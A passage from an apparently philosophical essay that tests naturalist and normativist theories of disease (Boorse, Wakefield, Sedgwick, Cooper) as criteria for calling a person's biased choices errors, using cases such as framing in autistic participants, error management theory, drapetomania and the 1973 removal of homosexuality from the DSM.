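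Werkhoven concedes that these considerations may not decide between two theories that differ over one disputed condition, and offers another rule for such cases. To find out whether short-sightedness is a disease, we have to compare short-sighted people with others, so short-sightedness cannot define the comparison group. Species and sex escape this rule because it is odd to ask whether being a parrot, or being female, is a disease. The rule works less well for age. Some doctors do argue that ageing is a disease, and if their question makes sense, the rule removes age from Boorse's list. Werkhoven answers that we usually ask whether someone is healthy for her age, but this describes how we talk and doesn't show that we should talk that way. Hershenov (2020), in *A naturalist response to Kingma’s critique of naturalist accounts of disease*, also maintains that naturalists can defend their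 classes and goals without arguing in a circle or relying on values.

Doctors who measure bone density have had to choose a group to compare patients with. Bones thin with age, so a woman of 75 may have typical bones for her age and still be likely to break a hip. In 1994 the World Health Organization defined osteoporosis as a bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. By 2007 it was comparing men over 50 with white women in their twenties. Under Boorse's theory, this comparison group is the wrong age and, for the men, the wrong sex. Specialists defend the comparison because men and women with the same measured density have about the same risk of fracture.

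Boorse has suggested that old age may not be a distinct stage in the human design, in which case young adults could be the right comparison for old people. But this does not explain why doctors compare men with women, and he admits that it would make the menopause a disease. Binney's *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) describes similar adjustments for children, whom doctors compare by puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass as well as age and sex. Binney argues that doctors calibrate these reference classes to what they already know about health and disease, and choose them partly to predict fractures.

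A woman's risk of breaking her hip is a fact, but doctors sort patients by that risk because broken hips are bad for patients. Boorse could reply that the doctors have mixed a practical concern with a theoretical concept. But medical usage is his main evidence for his theory, so he can't dismiss many such cases.

### How far below average is too far

Even after choosing a class, someone has to decide where normal function ends. Boorse writes that this cutoff "can only be conventionally chosen". He adds that its exact position rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard.

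Where the line is drawn matters more for traits that vary gradually from normal to abnormal. If scores follow a bell curve, classifying people as abnormal when they score more than one standard deviation below the average includes 16% of people, while using two standard deviations includes 2.3%. *Reframing the Disease Debate and Defending the Biostatistical Theory* (Schwartz, 2014) gives attention deficit disorder and depression as conditions for which the main dispute is where to draw the line.

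A conventional line need not express a value, since a committee could pick it by drawing lots. But people often choose a particular line for practical reasons. The World Health Organization's line for osteoporosis included about 30% of post-menopausal women, roughly the share who would suffer a fracture in their lifetime. Its experts wanted to identify as many women who would have fractures as possible without diagnosing too many who never would. Boorse allows in a footnote that if the line varies between functions for reasons of value, disease may be value-laden "in this minimal way".

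Schwartz defends Boorse's theory but thinks philosophers should present definitions of disease as proposals for how to use the word, rather than as discoveries about what it means, and argue about which proposal would best serve biology and medicine. Such arguments are normative, but some of the norms could be scientific ones, such as clarity, that require no view of how anyone ought to live. But Schwartz also supports the theory by linking it to an account of justice in health care, which brings in the kind of values Boorse wanted to avoid.

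### Biases that nearly everyone shares

Boorse left psychological applications out of his 1977 paper, but his definition is easy to extend to reasoning. A person would be in error if some process of judgement or choice worked less efficiently in her than is typical for people of her age and sex.

Many of the best-known biases are a problem for this approach because they are typical. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem with two combined choices, most people picked the pair that was worse whatever happened. If error means departing from the majority, the few who picked the better pair made the mistake. Boorse's definition avoids that conclusion because it allows for unusually good function, but it gives no reason to say that anything went wrong with the majority.

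Boorse can treat some universal conditions as diseases even without the environmental clause. Nearly everyone has tooth decay, but people have it in different places. At any given spot on a tooth, most people's enamel is sound, so each cavity is a local departure from the norm. Similarly, everyone makes slips in arithmetic, but most people get any particular easy sum right, so each slip is atypical. But a shared bias pushes most people in the same direction on the same problem. A statistical criterion therefore identifies scattered slips as errors but misses the systematic ones, which an adviser most needs to recognise.

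Boorse could also test his definition against a medical nomenclature with thousands of entries. Psychologists have lists of biases, but compiled them largely by comparing people's answers with logic, probability or consistency. If they had compared each answer with the most common one, framing would not be on those lists.

### People who resist framing

Several studies suggest that autistic people are less susceptible to framing than other people. In a 2008 study by De Martino and colleagues, each participant received a sum such as £50 and had to choose between keeping part of it for certain and gambling. The sure option was worded as "keep £20" on some trials and "lose £30" on others, but both left her with £20. The framing effect is the percentage of trials on which she gambled when the sure option mentioned a loss, minus the percentage when it mentioned a gain. They found a much smaller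 effect in autistic participants, with a difference between the groups of 3.62 standard deviations.

This difference is extraordinarily large for psychology. Shah, Catmur and Bird (2016), in *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder*, calculated that if it was accurate, four people in each group would be enough to detect it. They tested 20 autistic participants and 20 others, matched for age, IQ, sex and alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. The autistic group again showed the smaller framing effect, but the difference was only 0.80 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 1.44. The autistic participants still gambled significantly more when the sure option was worded as a loss.

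*Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* (Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar task, run online with 27 autistic adults and a comparison group of 25 others. The comparison group gambled on 53.3% of trials when the sure option mentioned a loss and 28.5% when it mentioned a gain, a framing effect of about 25 percentage points. The autistic group gambled on 35.5% and 30.5%, an effect of about 5 points. The difference between the groups was a little over 0.8 standard deviations, close to the figure that Shah, Catmur and Bird obtained. The autistic group's effect was not statistically significant, but a sample of 27 is too small to show that there was none.

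People often switch their preference between two products when an experimenter changes a third, less desirable one. In a related experiment, Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, found that autistic adults did this less. There is less support for the broader claim that autistic people are more rational. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, by Bastan, Beck and Surtees, compared reasoning in social and non-social settings. Autistic participants described themselves as less intuitive, but their performance did not show meaningfully more deliberation. This study did not repeat the framing experiments, so both results could be right.

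Suppose that the smaller framing effect is real, and that one autistic participant answers the same way whatever the wording. If typical answers set the standard, her consistency is the error. Under Boorse's theory, whether she has a defect depends on which process we examine. She may compare the options better than most people do. But researchers have attributed the smaller effect to emotional signals having less influence on autistic people's decisions. If responding to such signals typically helps people survive, then this process works less efficiently in her than is typical, and the theory counts that as a defect.

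Some evidence suggests that a person can have a faculty that works well and still make less consistent choices. Shah, Catmur and Bird asked participants to count their own heartbeats without taking their pulse. Across both groups, the more accurate counters showed larger framing effects, with a correlation of 0.37. So even if we knew how well each of someone's faculties worked, we could not infer from that alone how good her choices were.

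Molins and colleagues also had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Autistic participants accepted about 21 of 45 offers on average, and the others about 14. An economist might regard refusing free money as a mistake, while someone else might admire refusing an unfair share. Knowing which response is more common does not help decide which of these views is right.

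### Whether the environment could be to blame

Under the environmental clause, Boorse can call irritated lungs diseased even where everyone has them, so a naturalist might hope to use the clause for shared biases. It would cover some possible cases, such as a town where slot machines had made everyone equally impatient.

Most of the biases in question do not look like this. Automatic enrolment greatly raised participation in pension plans without damaging anyone's ability to choose. It relied on a tendency to leave things as they are, which people presumably already had. If that tendency is inborn, the clause does not apply, and Boorse accepts that his theory rules out a universal genetic disease.

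The clause also needs a baseline. We can say that polluted air limits lungs because we know how they work in clean air, but we have no comparable baseline for judgement. People learn to read, count and compare percentages from their surroundings, and someone who grew up without these influences would not be free of bias. To decide which influences limit a person's reasoning and which make it possible, we would need a standard of good reasoning. That standard might be truth, which is not a value in the relevant sense, but then we would be identifying error by truth rather than by what is typical.

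### The saver, the gourmand and the donor

The woman who keeps postponing her pension is typical by some comparisons. Most of the employees in Choi and colleagues' survey who planned to save more did not follow through either. Most staff lack a workplace pension at a company where they have to sign up, but few do at one that enrols them automatically. A statistical criterion could therefore count her failure to save as an error at the second company but not at the first, although she might care about her old age equally at both.

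Boorse can say that the journalist who became a food columnist had a disease, because his stroke damaged brain tissue that no longer did its typical job. Calling this a disease leaves open whether the change was bad for the man, so Boorse can fairly answer the objection that being a gourmand did him no harm. But the diagnosis concerns the tissue and not the new preference, so an adviser who knew all about the lesion would still not know whether to help the man satisfy that preference.

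The woman who pays for mosquito nets is atypical, so a simple count would class her giving as an error. Boorse's theory may do the same, if a typical function of human concern is to help people raise their own children and hers does this less well because it extends to strangers. This result depends on the choice of goals as well as the reference class. Boorse concedes that an organism's behaviour serves several goals at once, including the survival of its species, and that a biologist's interests help determine which goals count as highest. He takes his own choice, individual survival and reproduction, from physiology textbooks. That choice may be right for understanding kidneys, but it does not show that the woman is making a mistake when she cares about other people's children.

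An adviser can still use statistics as a warning. If someone who never spends more than £500 at once tries to send £20,000 to someone she has never paid before, it is sensible to ask her why, because such payments often result from fraud, in which people act on false beliefs. If she explains that she is paying her builder and shows the invoice, the payment is still just as unusual, but there is no longer any reason to stop it.

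The same problem would remain even if naturalists could show that facts alone determine the class, the goals and the cut-off. An adviser might then establish that the user plans for old age less efficiently than is typical for women of 35. Boorse would readily agree that this does not settle whether anyone should correct her. He designed his concept of disease so that a doctor could diagnose a condition and still have good reason not to treat it. This separation protects the theory from many objections about values, but it also makes the theory fail the authority test, because the adviser would still have to decide whether to move her money on payday.

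## Error as failure of an evolved function

Boorse identifies a part's function by what it typically does now. Many biologists and philosophers ask instead why the part exists. Animals have hearts today because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood well left more descendants. On this account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, and a trait that cannot produce that effect is dysfunctional, however common the failure is. A bias in reasoning is then a mistake if it comes from a mental process that fails to do what selection favoured it for.

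On this account, a widely shared condition can count as a failure, which was rarely possible on Boorse's statistical account. The philosopher Ruth Millikan gives the example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though hardly any do. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, use her account to treat short-sightedness as a breakdown of the visual system, although it affects 70–90% of some Asian populations. If most of the eyes in a population can fail, perhaps most people's reasoning can too.

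### Wakefield's account of dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield built a theory of disorder on this notion of function. He holds that a person has a disorder if some mechanism inside her cannot perform its natural function and the failure harms her by the standards of her culture. He regards the dysfunction as a matter of fact and the harm as a value judgement. In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (2014), Wakefield agrees with Boorse that dysfunction is factual, though they disagree about what a function is. Both think a factual requirement protects medicine from political abuse, because disapproving of a dissident is then not enough to diagnose him with a disorder. A similar requirement would protect the user from an adviser that called every habit it disliked a bias.

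Doctors often know that something has failed before they know how it works, and Wakefield's theory allows for this. He points out that people understood water as the thirst-quenching stuff in rivers and lakes, and worked out that snow and steam were forms of it, long before chemists discovered that it was H2O. Fagerberg (2023), in *Medical Disorder Is Not a Black Box Essentialist Concept*, explains that Wakefield treats function similarly. People start from clear examples, such as sight, and count as a function anything that shares their underlying nature, whatever that turns out to be. Scientists then investigate this unknown nature, the "black box", and find that it is natural selection.

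Some failures of reasoning do seem recognisable as failures of an evolved function. McKay and Dennett describe two patients who each believed that their own reflection was a stranger. Tests showed that one had trouble processing faces, while the other processed faces normally but could not make sense of mirrors. Even without the tests, it was clear that something had gone wrong. When a woman puts off her pension, it is much harder to tell from her behaviour alone whether a mechanism is failing or working normally.

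### False alarms that pay

A mechanism can also make mistakes while doing what selection favoured. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 100 units of fitness (roughly, its expected number of descendants). If it runs and there is no predator, it loses 1 unit. When the chance of a predator is p, the animal loses 100p units on average by staying and 1 − p by running, so running is better whenever p is above 1/101, or just under 1%. If that chance is 2%, then over 100 rustles an animal that always runs is wrong 98 times on average and loses 98 units, while one that always stays is wrong only twice but loses 200.

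Haselton and Buss named this idea error management theory in 2000, and Haselton and Nettle developed it into a general account of bias in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). They work out how strong the evidence for a threat should be before an animal acts on it. They measure that strength with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the threat is real divided by its probability if it is not. The best threshold is roughly the odds against the threat, multiplied by the harm from a false alarm and divided by the harm from a miss. If sticks are nine times as common as snakes and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 9/50, or 0.18. The animal should then treat a shape as a snake even when the evidence is five times as probable if the shape is a stick.

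In other cases, believing too little is the less harmful error. Haselton and Nettle imagine a woman judging whether a man will stay and help to raise a child. If 60% of men would stay, and rejecting a reliable man does her 5 units of harm while being deserted does her 30, she should believe in a man's commitment only when the evidence is at least about four times as probable for a man who will stay as for one who will leave.

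Haselton and Nettle collect evidence that biases favour the less harmful mistake. In experiments, listeners judged approaching sounds to be faster and closer than matched sounds that were moving away. People overestimate how often electric shocks accompany pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets. One bout of sickness can make an animal avoid a food for life, but vampire bats, which live on fresh blood and have little risk of food poisoning, do not form such aversions. First-year business students were more likely than second-years to take an unreturned phone call as a snub, and newcomers have more to lose from missing a real snub. Darkness strengthens stereotypes of other ethnic groups as violent but has little effect on stereotypes of them as lazy or ignorant.

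Nobody has measured how much a snub or a missed snake harmed people's ancestors, and in many cases Haselton and Nettle start from a known bias and argue that one error was plausibly more harmful than the other. If people had turned out to be too trusting of strangers, a theorist could have pointed to the harm of losing a useful ally. The outlets and the bats are stronger evidence because they show that the bias is absent where the theory implies it should be absent. An outlet is more dangerous than most snakes people now meet, but it did not threaten their ancestors.

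Haselton and Buss (2003) conclude in *Biases in Social Judgment* that demonstrating a bias does not by itself demonstrate a flaw. That is fair if a flaw means a defect in the mechanism, but a mechanism without defects can still leave someone badly wrong. They argue that selection favoured men who overestimated women's sexual interest, because missing an opportunity reduced a man's number of descendants more than a wasted courtship did. A man who wrongly thinks that a colleague is attracted to him may therefore have a mind that is working as selected, but he is still wrong about her, and an adviser has a good reason to tell him so.

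McKay and Dennett make the same distinction with two imaginary watches. A $20,000 Bolex that loses ten seconds a day is malfunctioning if its maker promised greater accuracy. A cheap Schmasio that loses a minute a day is working properly if its maker promised no better, even though it is less accurate than the Bolex. Likewise, we can't tell how accurate someone's judgement is from the fact that it works as evolution selected it to.

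### False beliefs that help

Haselton and Nettle say that someone has adopted a belief if she behaves or reasons as though it were true. But a walker can think "that is probably a stick" and still step back in case it is a snake. Her belief is accurate and her caution is sensible, so error management theory has not yet shown that selection favours false beliefs.

McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that evolved because they were useful. They set three conditions. The false belief must have helped people's ancestors systematically, not by luck, as when a man gets the departure time wrong and misses a plane that crashes. It must be a real belief, not just a cautious way of acting. And the belief itself must have been useful, not just the system that produced it. They conclude that, of the candidates they consider, only positive illusions qualify, such as people's inflated views of their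 own abilities and prospects. Haselton and Nettle explain optimism by arguing that when trying and failing does little harm, someone who overrates her chances will try more often and miss fewer opportunities.

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, report that some commentators saw no convincing evidence of useful false beliefs, while others thought the evidence was obvious and widespread. Even one useful false belief would mean that a mechanism can perform its evolved function by getting something wrong. If selection favoured patients who overrated their chances of recovery, a patient who estimated hers correctly might have a mechanism that was failing to perform its function. Yet few people would want an adviser to talk her out of her accurate belief.

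### Values that selection did not aim at

By this criterion, things that people value can also count as mistakes. Haselton and Nettle list cooperating when one could safely cheat as an error, though a minor one that protects people from being expelled from their group. By this standard, a man who returns a lost wallet he found on an empty street has failed to notice that he could keep it. But he might say that he did notice and returned it because it wasn't his.

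Whether the woman who buys mosquito nets is making an error depends on how we describe the function of concern for others. Her concern is failing if its function is to help relatives and neighbours who may return the favour, but working well if its function is to make people respond to suffering they know about. McKay and Dennett discuss a similar problem with the immune system, which attacks a transplanted heart that would save the patient's life. It succeeds at attacking foreign matter but fails at keeping the body healthy. Millikan would settle this by looking at history. Transplants played no part in the evolution of the immune system, so it is functioning normally when it attacks one. But in the past, attacking foreign matter was how the system kept bodies healthy, and helping neighbours was often how people responded to suffering. We therefore can't tell from history alone which description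 to use when a trait does one of these things without the other.

Contraception and adoption raise the same difficulty. Selection presumably favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and parental love because it kept those children alive. A couple who use contraception satisfy the desire without having children, and a couple who adopt love a child who does not carry their genes. Most people regard these as reasonable ways to live, and many adoptive parents value nothing more than their child. Ereshefsky reports that Boorse, replying to examples of people who give up reproduction for other pursuits, says that goals that lower fitness are ethical choices and lie outside biology. But an adviser who accepted this would still need a way to tell an ethical choice from a mistake, which the criterion was supposed to provide.

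Much of what people value may have no selected function. *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino 1995) suggests that religion, politics, music, art and arithmetic are probably by-products of abilities that selection favoured for other reasons. Ereshefsky cites evidence that women's capacity for orgasm is a by-product of selection on men. If so, a woman who loses it has no evolutionary dysfunction, but she may reasonably want a doctor's help.

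Doctors regard acalculia, an inability to do arithmetic, as a disorder. Lilienfeld and Marino raise this as a problem for Wakefield because arithmetic was not itself selected for. Wakefield answers that arithmetic is a side effect of brain systems working as they were selected to, so if someone cannot learn it despite good teaching, one of those systems must have failed. Lilienfeld and Marino (1999) reply in *Essentialism Revisited* that this reasoning would count too many things as disorders. Someone who cannot cook because she has lost the use of her arms would have a "cooking disorder". Wakefield's answer also does not help with ordinary mistakes. Someone who overestimates what saving £50 a month will come to has made an error, but her brain may be working as it was selected to, because natural selection did not favour planning for retirement.

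### When the environment has changed

Some mechanisms do what they always did but now have worse effects. Lilienfeld and Marino (1999) give the example of hunger. Famines were once frequent, so hunger probably led people to store calories when food was plentiful. Where food is always plentiful, the same appetite contributes to obesity. In people who fear blood, the heart slows and blood pressure drops at the sight of it, which may have limited bleeding before there were bandages. Wakefield accepts that such mismatches can harm people but denies that they are disorders, because "that is how humans are designed". Lilienfeld and Marino object that people regard several of these conditions as disorders.

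One of their examples is short-sightedness. When a young child reads, the blurred image on the retina seems to make the eye keep growing until it is too long. Lilienfeld and Marino conclude that such an eye has worked as designed, given the image it received. McKay and Dennett, who also define function by evolutionary history, treat short-sightedness as a breakdown. People who share this definition disagree even about an eye, so they are unlikely to agree about whether impatience is a malfunction.

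The user's trouble saving could be explained as either a mismatch or a malfunction. Where food rotted and few people reached seventy, those who took what they could get today may have left more descendants. Her spending would then be a mismatch between a normally working, impatient mind and a world with pensions, and so not a mistake. But many ancestors also lived through winters, and those who could not bring themselves to store food may have starved. In that case, the planning behind her January promise works as it was selected to, and something fails in the spring. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on whether she regrets the spending.

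A naturalist could avoid guesswork about ancestors by asking what would raise a person's fitness today. He could then call a craving for sugar a mistake, but he would also have to call contraception one of the largest mistakes people make, and sperm donation one of the wisest things a man can do. If he keeps the ancestral environment as the standard, neither the craving nor the contraception counts as a mistake. He would have to choose between the two environments, and the history of selection doesn't determine which one is the right standard.

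McKay and Dennett find a similar difficulty with alcohol. It played no part in the evolution of belief, so they ask whether false beliefs formed while tipsy are a failure of the system or are like the errors of a watch left in a hot oven for an hour. They do not think any distinction between failure and normal limits can settle such disputes decisively, because the two categories overlap.

### Biases as savings of effort

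Thinking takes time, so a person who always worked out the best choice would often lose more than she gained. Resource rationality is the view that a good way of deciding gives the best results after subtracting the value of the time and effort spent thinking. Suppose the user always takes the cheapest flight on the first page of results. A full search would take an hour and save £6 on average. Her habit is biased, because she sometimes overpays and never underpays, but if an hour is worth more than £6 to her, a full search would on average leave her worse off. McKay and Dennett cite Gigerenzer and colleagues, who have studied many simple rules of this kind and argue that these rules work well given people's limited time and computing power.

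Evolution may explain how people came to have good shortcuts. If many biases were the best use of limited computation in ancestral environments, an AI could work out in advance which planners people are likely to have, and so narrow down the possible rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they also object that people's goals are not evolution's. Selection would have tuned a shortcut to produce descendants, so an observer who assumes that the shortcut serves a person's goals well will infer that she wants descendants, which would be wrong for the couple who use contraception.

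People also learn shortcuts during their own lives. The user may have found that the first page is usually good enough, in which case her habit is tuned to what she finds rewarding. This explanation avoids the assumption about evolution, but an observer still has to know what she wants before he can say whether the habit is a mistake. If she would gladly search for an hour to save £6, the habit wastes her money.

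We can still identify some errors with only modest assumptions about people's goals. The employees who gave up their employer's match lost an average of about $650 a year on a salary of $50,000. Avoiding some paperwork may have been worth that much to them, but this is unlikely, and we can judge that without knowing anything about how humans evolved.

### Whether anyone can find the functions

Lilienfeld and Marino (1995) admit that it may be impossible to establish whether a capacity such as musical ability ever affected fitness. One of their reviewers suggested that musicians might have attracted more mates. Wakefield could fairly reply that difficulty in finding a function does not show that there isn't one, since we will never know most facts about the distant past. But an adviser cannot use a criterion if nobody can find out whether it is met.

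Lilienfeld and Marino's main objection would apply even if we knew a trait's evolutionary history. Selection often favours intermediate levels of a trait and gradually disfavours levels further from the middle. Blood pressure probably evolved this way, and anxiety may have too. For such traits, no point separates the levels that were selected from those that count as failures. The best level also differs between individuals, because it depends on their other traits. Wakefield replies that a vague boundary is not a problem if there are clear cases on both sides. Lilienfeld and Marino answer that these traits have no boundary at all, not even a vague one. If patience evolved like blood pressure, a biologist could say that one woman is less patient than another, but not that her lower level of patience is an error.

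A mechanism can also work properly on bad information. Wakefield argues that panic attacks are dysfunctional when they occur in response to things that are not dangerous. Lilienfeld and Marino reply that many people with panic disorder believe a racing heart means a heart attack, so their alarm system is responding as it should to a signal of mortal danger. If this is right, the mistake is the belief about the heart, and a doctor can show that this belief is false without knowing what the alarm evolved to do.

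The gourmand patients show how hard it can be to say what has failed when the mechanism is a black box. The journalist's stroke damaged tissue that natural selection had shaped, so Wakefield could plausibly say that something in the journalist had failed. But the man could still taste, choose and enjoy food, and a keen interest in rich food might have served his ancestors well. Perhaps he had lost some mechanism that stops food from crowding out other interests. Nobody could say that his new passion for food was itself a failure without knowing how strong an interest in it natural selection favoured.

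### Whether biology supplies a standard

Ereshefsky argues that no branch of biology describes an organism's natural state. Taxonomists sort organisms into species by ancestry, not by a shared design. Geneticists grow genetically identical corn seeds in different soils and chart the results without treating any plant as more natural than another. Physiology textbooks describe a normal heart only as an idealised starting point for models of real ones. Similarly, two people with the same genes could grow up in different environments, one becoming patient and the other impatient, and genetics would give us no basis for saying which of them had turned out right.

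Wakefield can answer part of this. "Hearts exist because they pumped blood" is a claim about causes, and it can be true without any natural state or goal. His notion of dysfunction therefore plausibly passes the content test. But it is still open to Ereshefsky's objection that nothing in biology makes fitness the goal. Selection explains why people have a mechanism for suspecting strangers, but it does not follow that someone who has stopped suspecting them reasons worse. The decision to call departures from a selected effect "errors" comes from outside biology, so the criterion fails the selection test.

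Naturalists also have to choose between notions of function. On one hypothesis, feathers first kept birds' ancestors warm and only later helped them to fly. If function means the original effect, a bird that is warm but cannot fly has nothing wrong with its feathers. Wakefield could count later selection too, as Lilienfeld and Marino suggest. But reading is too recent for selection to have shaped it much, so on his account it has no function of its own. Boorse could give it one, because people who can read a warning label are more likely to survive. Some philosophers question whether disorder requires dysfunction. Garson, in *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, argues that there could be disorders in which no inner mechanism has failed, and Tsou argues that genuine mental disorders are biological kinds with harmful effects, whether or not they involve a dysfunction.

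Fagerberg came to think that many critics have misread Wakefield after reading Wakefield's long replies in *Defining Mental Disorder*, edited by Faucher and Forest. Wakefield makes a modest claim about the concept of disorder, that people call a condition a disorder when they believe that something has gone wrong inside a person and that this is bad. This claim would be true even if "gone wrong" had nothing to do with evolution. Fagerberg criticizes Wakefield's separate claim that function is a natural kind, like water, with selection as its essence. An essence normally explains why the members of a kind share many properties. Being H2O, for example, explains why samples of water freeze and boil at the same temperatures. But it is not clear what properties all functions share, or how selection would explain them.

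This criticism matters even more for bias. Clear errors in reasoning, such as wrong sums, false beliefs and choices that reverse when the wording changes, depart from truth or consistency, but many may come from mechanisms that are doing what they were selected to do. Johnson and colleagues (2013) argue that decision biases were often adaptive solutions to ancestral problems, and that the best attitude to risk changes when an animal is close to starving. A small, safe meal may not save it, so it should gamble on a larger one. This could help to explain why people take more risks when an experimenter describes outcomes as losses. But if error is the failure of an evolved function, the people who changed their choice when Tversky and Kahneman described the same 400 deaths in different words would then have made no error. Even the patients who mistook their reflections for strangers seemed to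 have something wrong with them because their belief was so plainly false.

### Why a person should care what selection favoured

Even if biologists solved all these problems and could tell the user what each of her mental processes evolved to do, she could still ask why that should matter to her. Selection favoured those processes because they gave her ancestors more descendants, and she may not want to have descendants.

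A defender of the criterion might answer that people usually want their evolved functions to work. Most people who lose their sight do want it back, but that is because they want to see, and they would want this just as much if sight were an accident of evolution. Ereshefsky mentions deaf people who do not want implants because they value their community and the absence of noise. They can agree with a surgeon about how the ear works and how it evolved, and still have no reason to accept the operation. Similarly, the mosquito-net donor could accept that her concern evolved to help her neighbours and keep paying for nets, because she wants to help the children who sleep under them.

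Evolutionary history can still be useful to an adviser. If someone runs from every rustle in a city park, the adviser could explain that her fear may suit a place with many deadly snakes, and that the chance of one here is about one in a million. That corrects a belief, and she may calm down. If she does not, the adviser could repeat the calculation with a loss of 100 for a bite and 1 for a needless run, and find that running is not worth it. But those losses were measured in descendants. To advise her properly, the adviser would have to replace them with how much she would mind a bite and a spoiled walk.

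## Error as what people judge to be bad

Whether a walker should run from a rustle in the grass depends on how much they would mind a snake bite. Normativists think disorder always depends on value judgements like this, so that a condition of body or mind is a disorder partly or wholly because people judge it to be bad. Applied to reasoning, their view would be that a bias is a pattern of judgement or choice that people disapprove of.

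### The case for normativism

Peter Sedgwick, a British writer on psychiatry, argued in 1973 that there are no diseases in nature. A fungus that destroys potatoes is a blight only because farmers want potatoes. If they wanted the fungus, they would see the potatoes as its feed. As a natural event, an old man's broken thigh bone is no more a failure than a leaf snapping off a twig in autumn. People call it an injury because they care whether he can walk. Sedgwick applied this argument to physical and mental illness alike, so he did not think the argument made psychiatry less respectable than surgery.

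The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt supported the view in 1974 with a historical case. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, many doctors regarded masturbation as a serious disease. They listed its symptoms, attributed deaths to it and operated on patients to cure it. Many of the complaints they were trying to explain, such as headaches, were real. Engelhardt concluded that values influence which conditions doctors call diseases and how they explain them.

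In 2002, the philosopher Rachel Cooper defined a disease as a condition that is bad to have, that makes us regard the person as unlucky, and that doctors might be able to treat. Cooper thinks no biological definition could replace this one, because what these conditions have in common is that they matter to people.

Normativism can explain why naturalists kept having to choose goals, comparison groups and environments that biology did not supply. In making these choices, they were deciding what to care about. But the argument is less persuasive for reasoning, which has its own standards, such as truth.

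### The disease of running away

In May 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, announced that slaves who ran away had a disease he named drapetomania. His report appeared in a reputable medical journal, according to the Jim Crow Museum's *Drapetomania* (2005), and he believed his findings justified slavery as medically necessary for the slaves themselves. The American broadcaster PBS describes him as highly respected and widely published.

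In *Diseases and Peculiarities of the Negro Race*, a version for a magazine that slaveholders read, Cartwright admitted that medical authorities did not know of the disease, but added that planters and overseers knew its main symptom well. He thought that masters caused it by being either too familiar with their slaves or cruel to them. He recommended whipping slaves who became sulky.

Cartwright observed that some slaves ran away, but to conclude that they were ill, he had to assume that serving a master was their proper condition. Without that assumption, he had observed only that people wanted to be free and acted on it. An adviser that learned from the planters what counts as bad would have made the same mistake by treating the desire for freedom, one of the strongest values a person can have, as a malfunction.

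### What psychiatrists decided in 1973

The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (1952) listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second edition (1968) listed it as a sexual deviation. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) describes how gay and lesbian activists disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971 and won places on its panels. In 1972 a gay psychiatrist joined them as "Dr. H Anonymous", in disguise because he feared for his career.

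The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) contains the argument for the change, written by Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist who worked on the manual. He proposed that a psychiatric disorder must regularly cause distress or regularly go with some general impairment in social functioning. Many gay people were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself met neither condition. Spitzer argued that if it were still called a disorder because society, or the profession, considered heterosexuality the best way to function, the manual would also have to list celibacy, vegetarianism, religious fanaticism, racism and male chauvinism.

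Spitzer also gave practical reasons for removing the diagnosis. People had used it to deny gay people their civil rights, and removing it would help answer critics who accused psychiatrists of acting as agents of social control. But he denied that the change meant homosexuality was "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality.

Historians disagree about how the decision passed through the committees. Drescher writes that the Nomenclature Committee, which was responsible for the manual, agreed with Spitzer. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, write that Spitzer expected to lose there and took the proposal to three other committees instead. The association's Assembly approved the change in November 1973, and its Board of Trustees approved it in December.

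The board removed homosexuality as such but added "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for gay people who were disturbed by their orientation or wanted to change it. Psychoanalysts who opposed the decision petitioned for a referendum of the members, and 58% of those who voted in 1974 supported the board. In 1980 the association replaced the new diagnosis with a similar one, which it dropped in 1987.

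### Whether values or evidence changed

On one reading, psychiatrists changed their values in 1973. Much of the evidence for the change was old. Alfred Kinsey had reported in 1948 that homosexual activity was common among men. In 1957 Evelyn Hooker had compared psychological test results from 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance in the gay men. Drescher writes that psychiatrists mostly ignored such research, and considers activism the most important cause of the change. Spitzer attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists and, Zachar and Kendler report, came away wanting to help them.

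On another reading, psychiatrists at last applied their own scientific standards. The APA Foundation attributes the decision to "careful evaluation of scientific evidence". The protests are consistent with this reading, because protesters can make people look at evidence they have ignored. Hooker's study contradicted a factual belief, common among psychiatrists at the time, that all gay men were severely disturbed.

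But it matters which scientific standard the psychiatrists are supposed to have applied. Boorse's theory classifies homosexuality as a disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that homosexuality involves no malfunction under any even moderately correct theory of biology or psychology. Wakefield considers it hopelessly controversial whether some forms of it do. If naturalists still disagree this much, psychiatrists could not have settled the question in 1973 just by asking whether something had failed.

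Psychiatrists settled whether homosexuality was a disorder by adopting Spitzer's definition, which required distress or impairment. Hooker's results helped to show that gay men need not be distressed or impaired, but they didn't show that a disorder has to involve either. A psychoanalyst could accept all her results and still regard the failure to become heterosexual as a disorder in itself. Spitzer similarly argued in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981) that the dispute was over a value judgement about heterosexuality, not a fact about homosexuality.

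Zachar and Kendler point out that psychiatrists who accepted the evidence and the definition could vote for the change even if they disagreed about whether homosexuality was desirable. Similarly, people who disagree about how to live may be able to agree on a rule for when an adviser should interfere.

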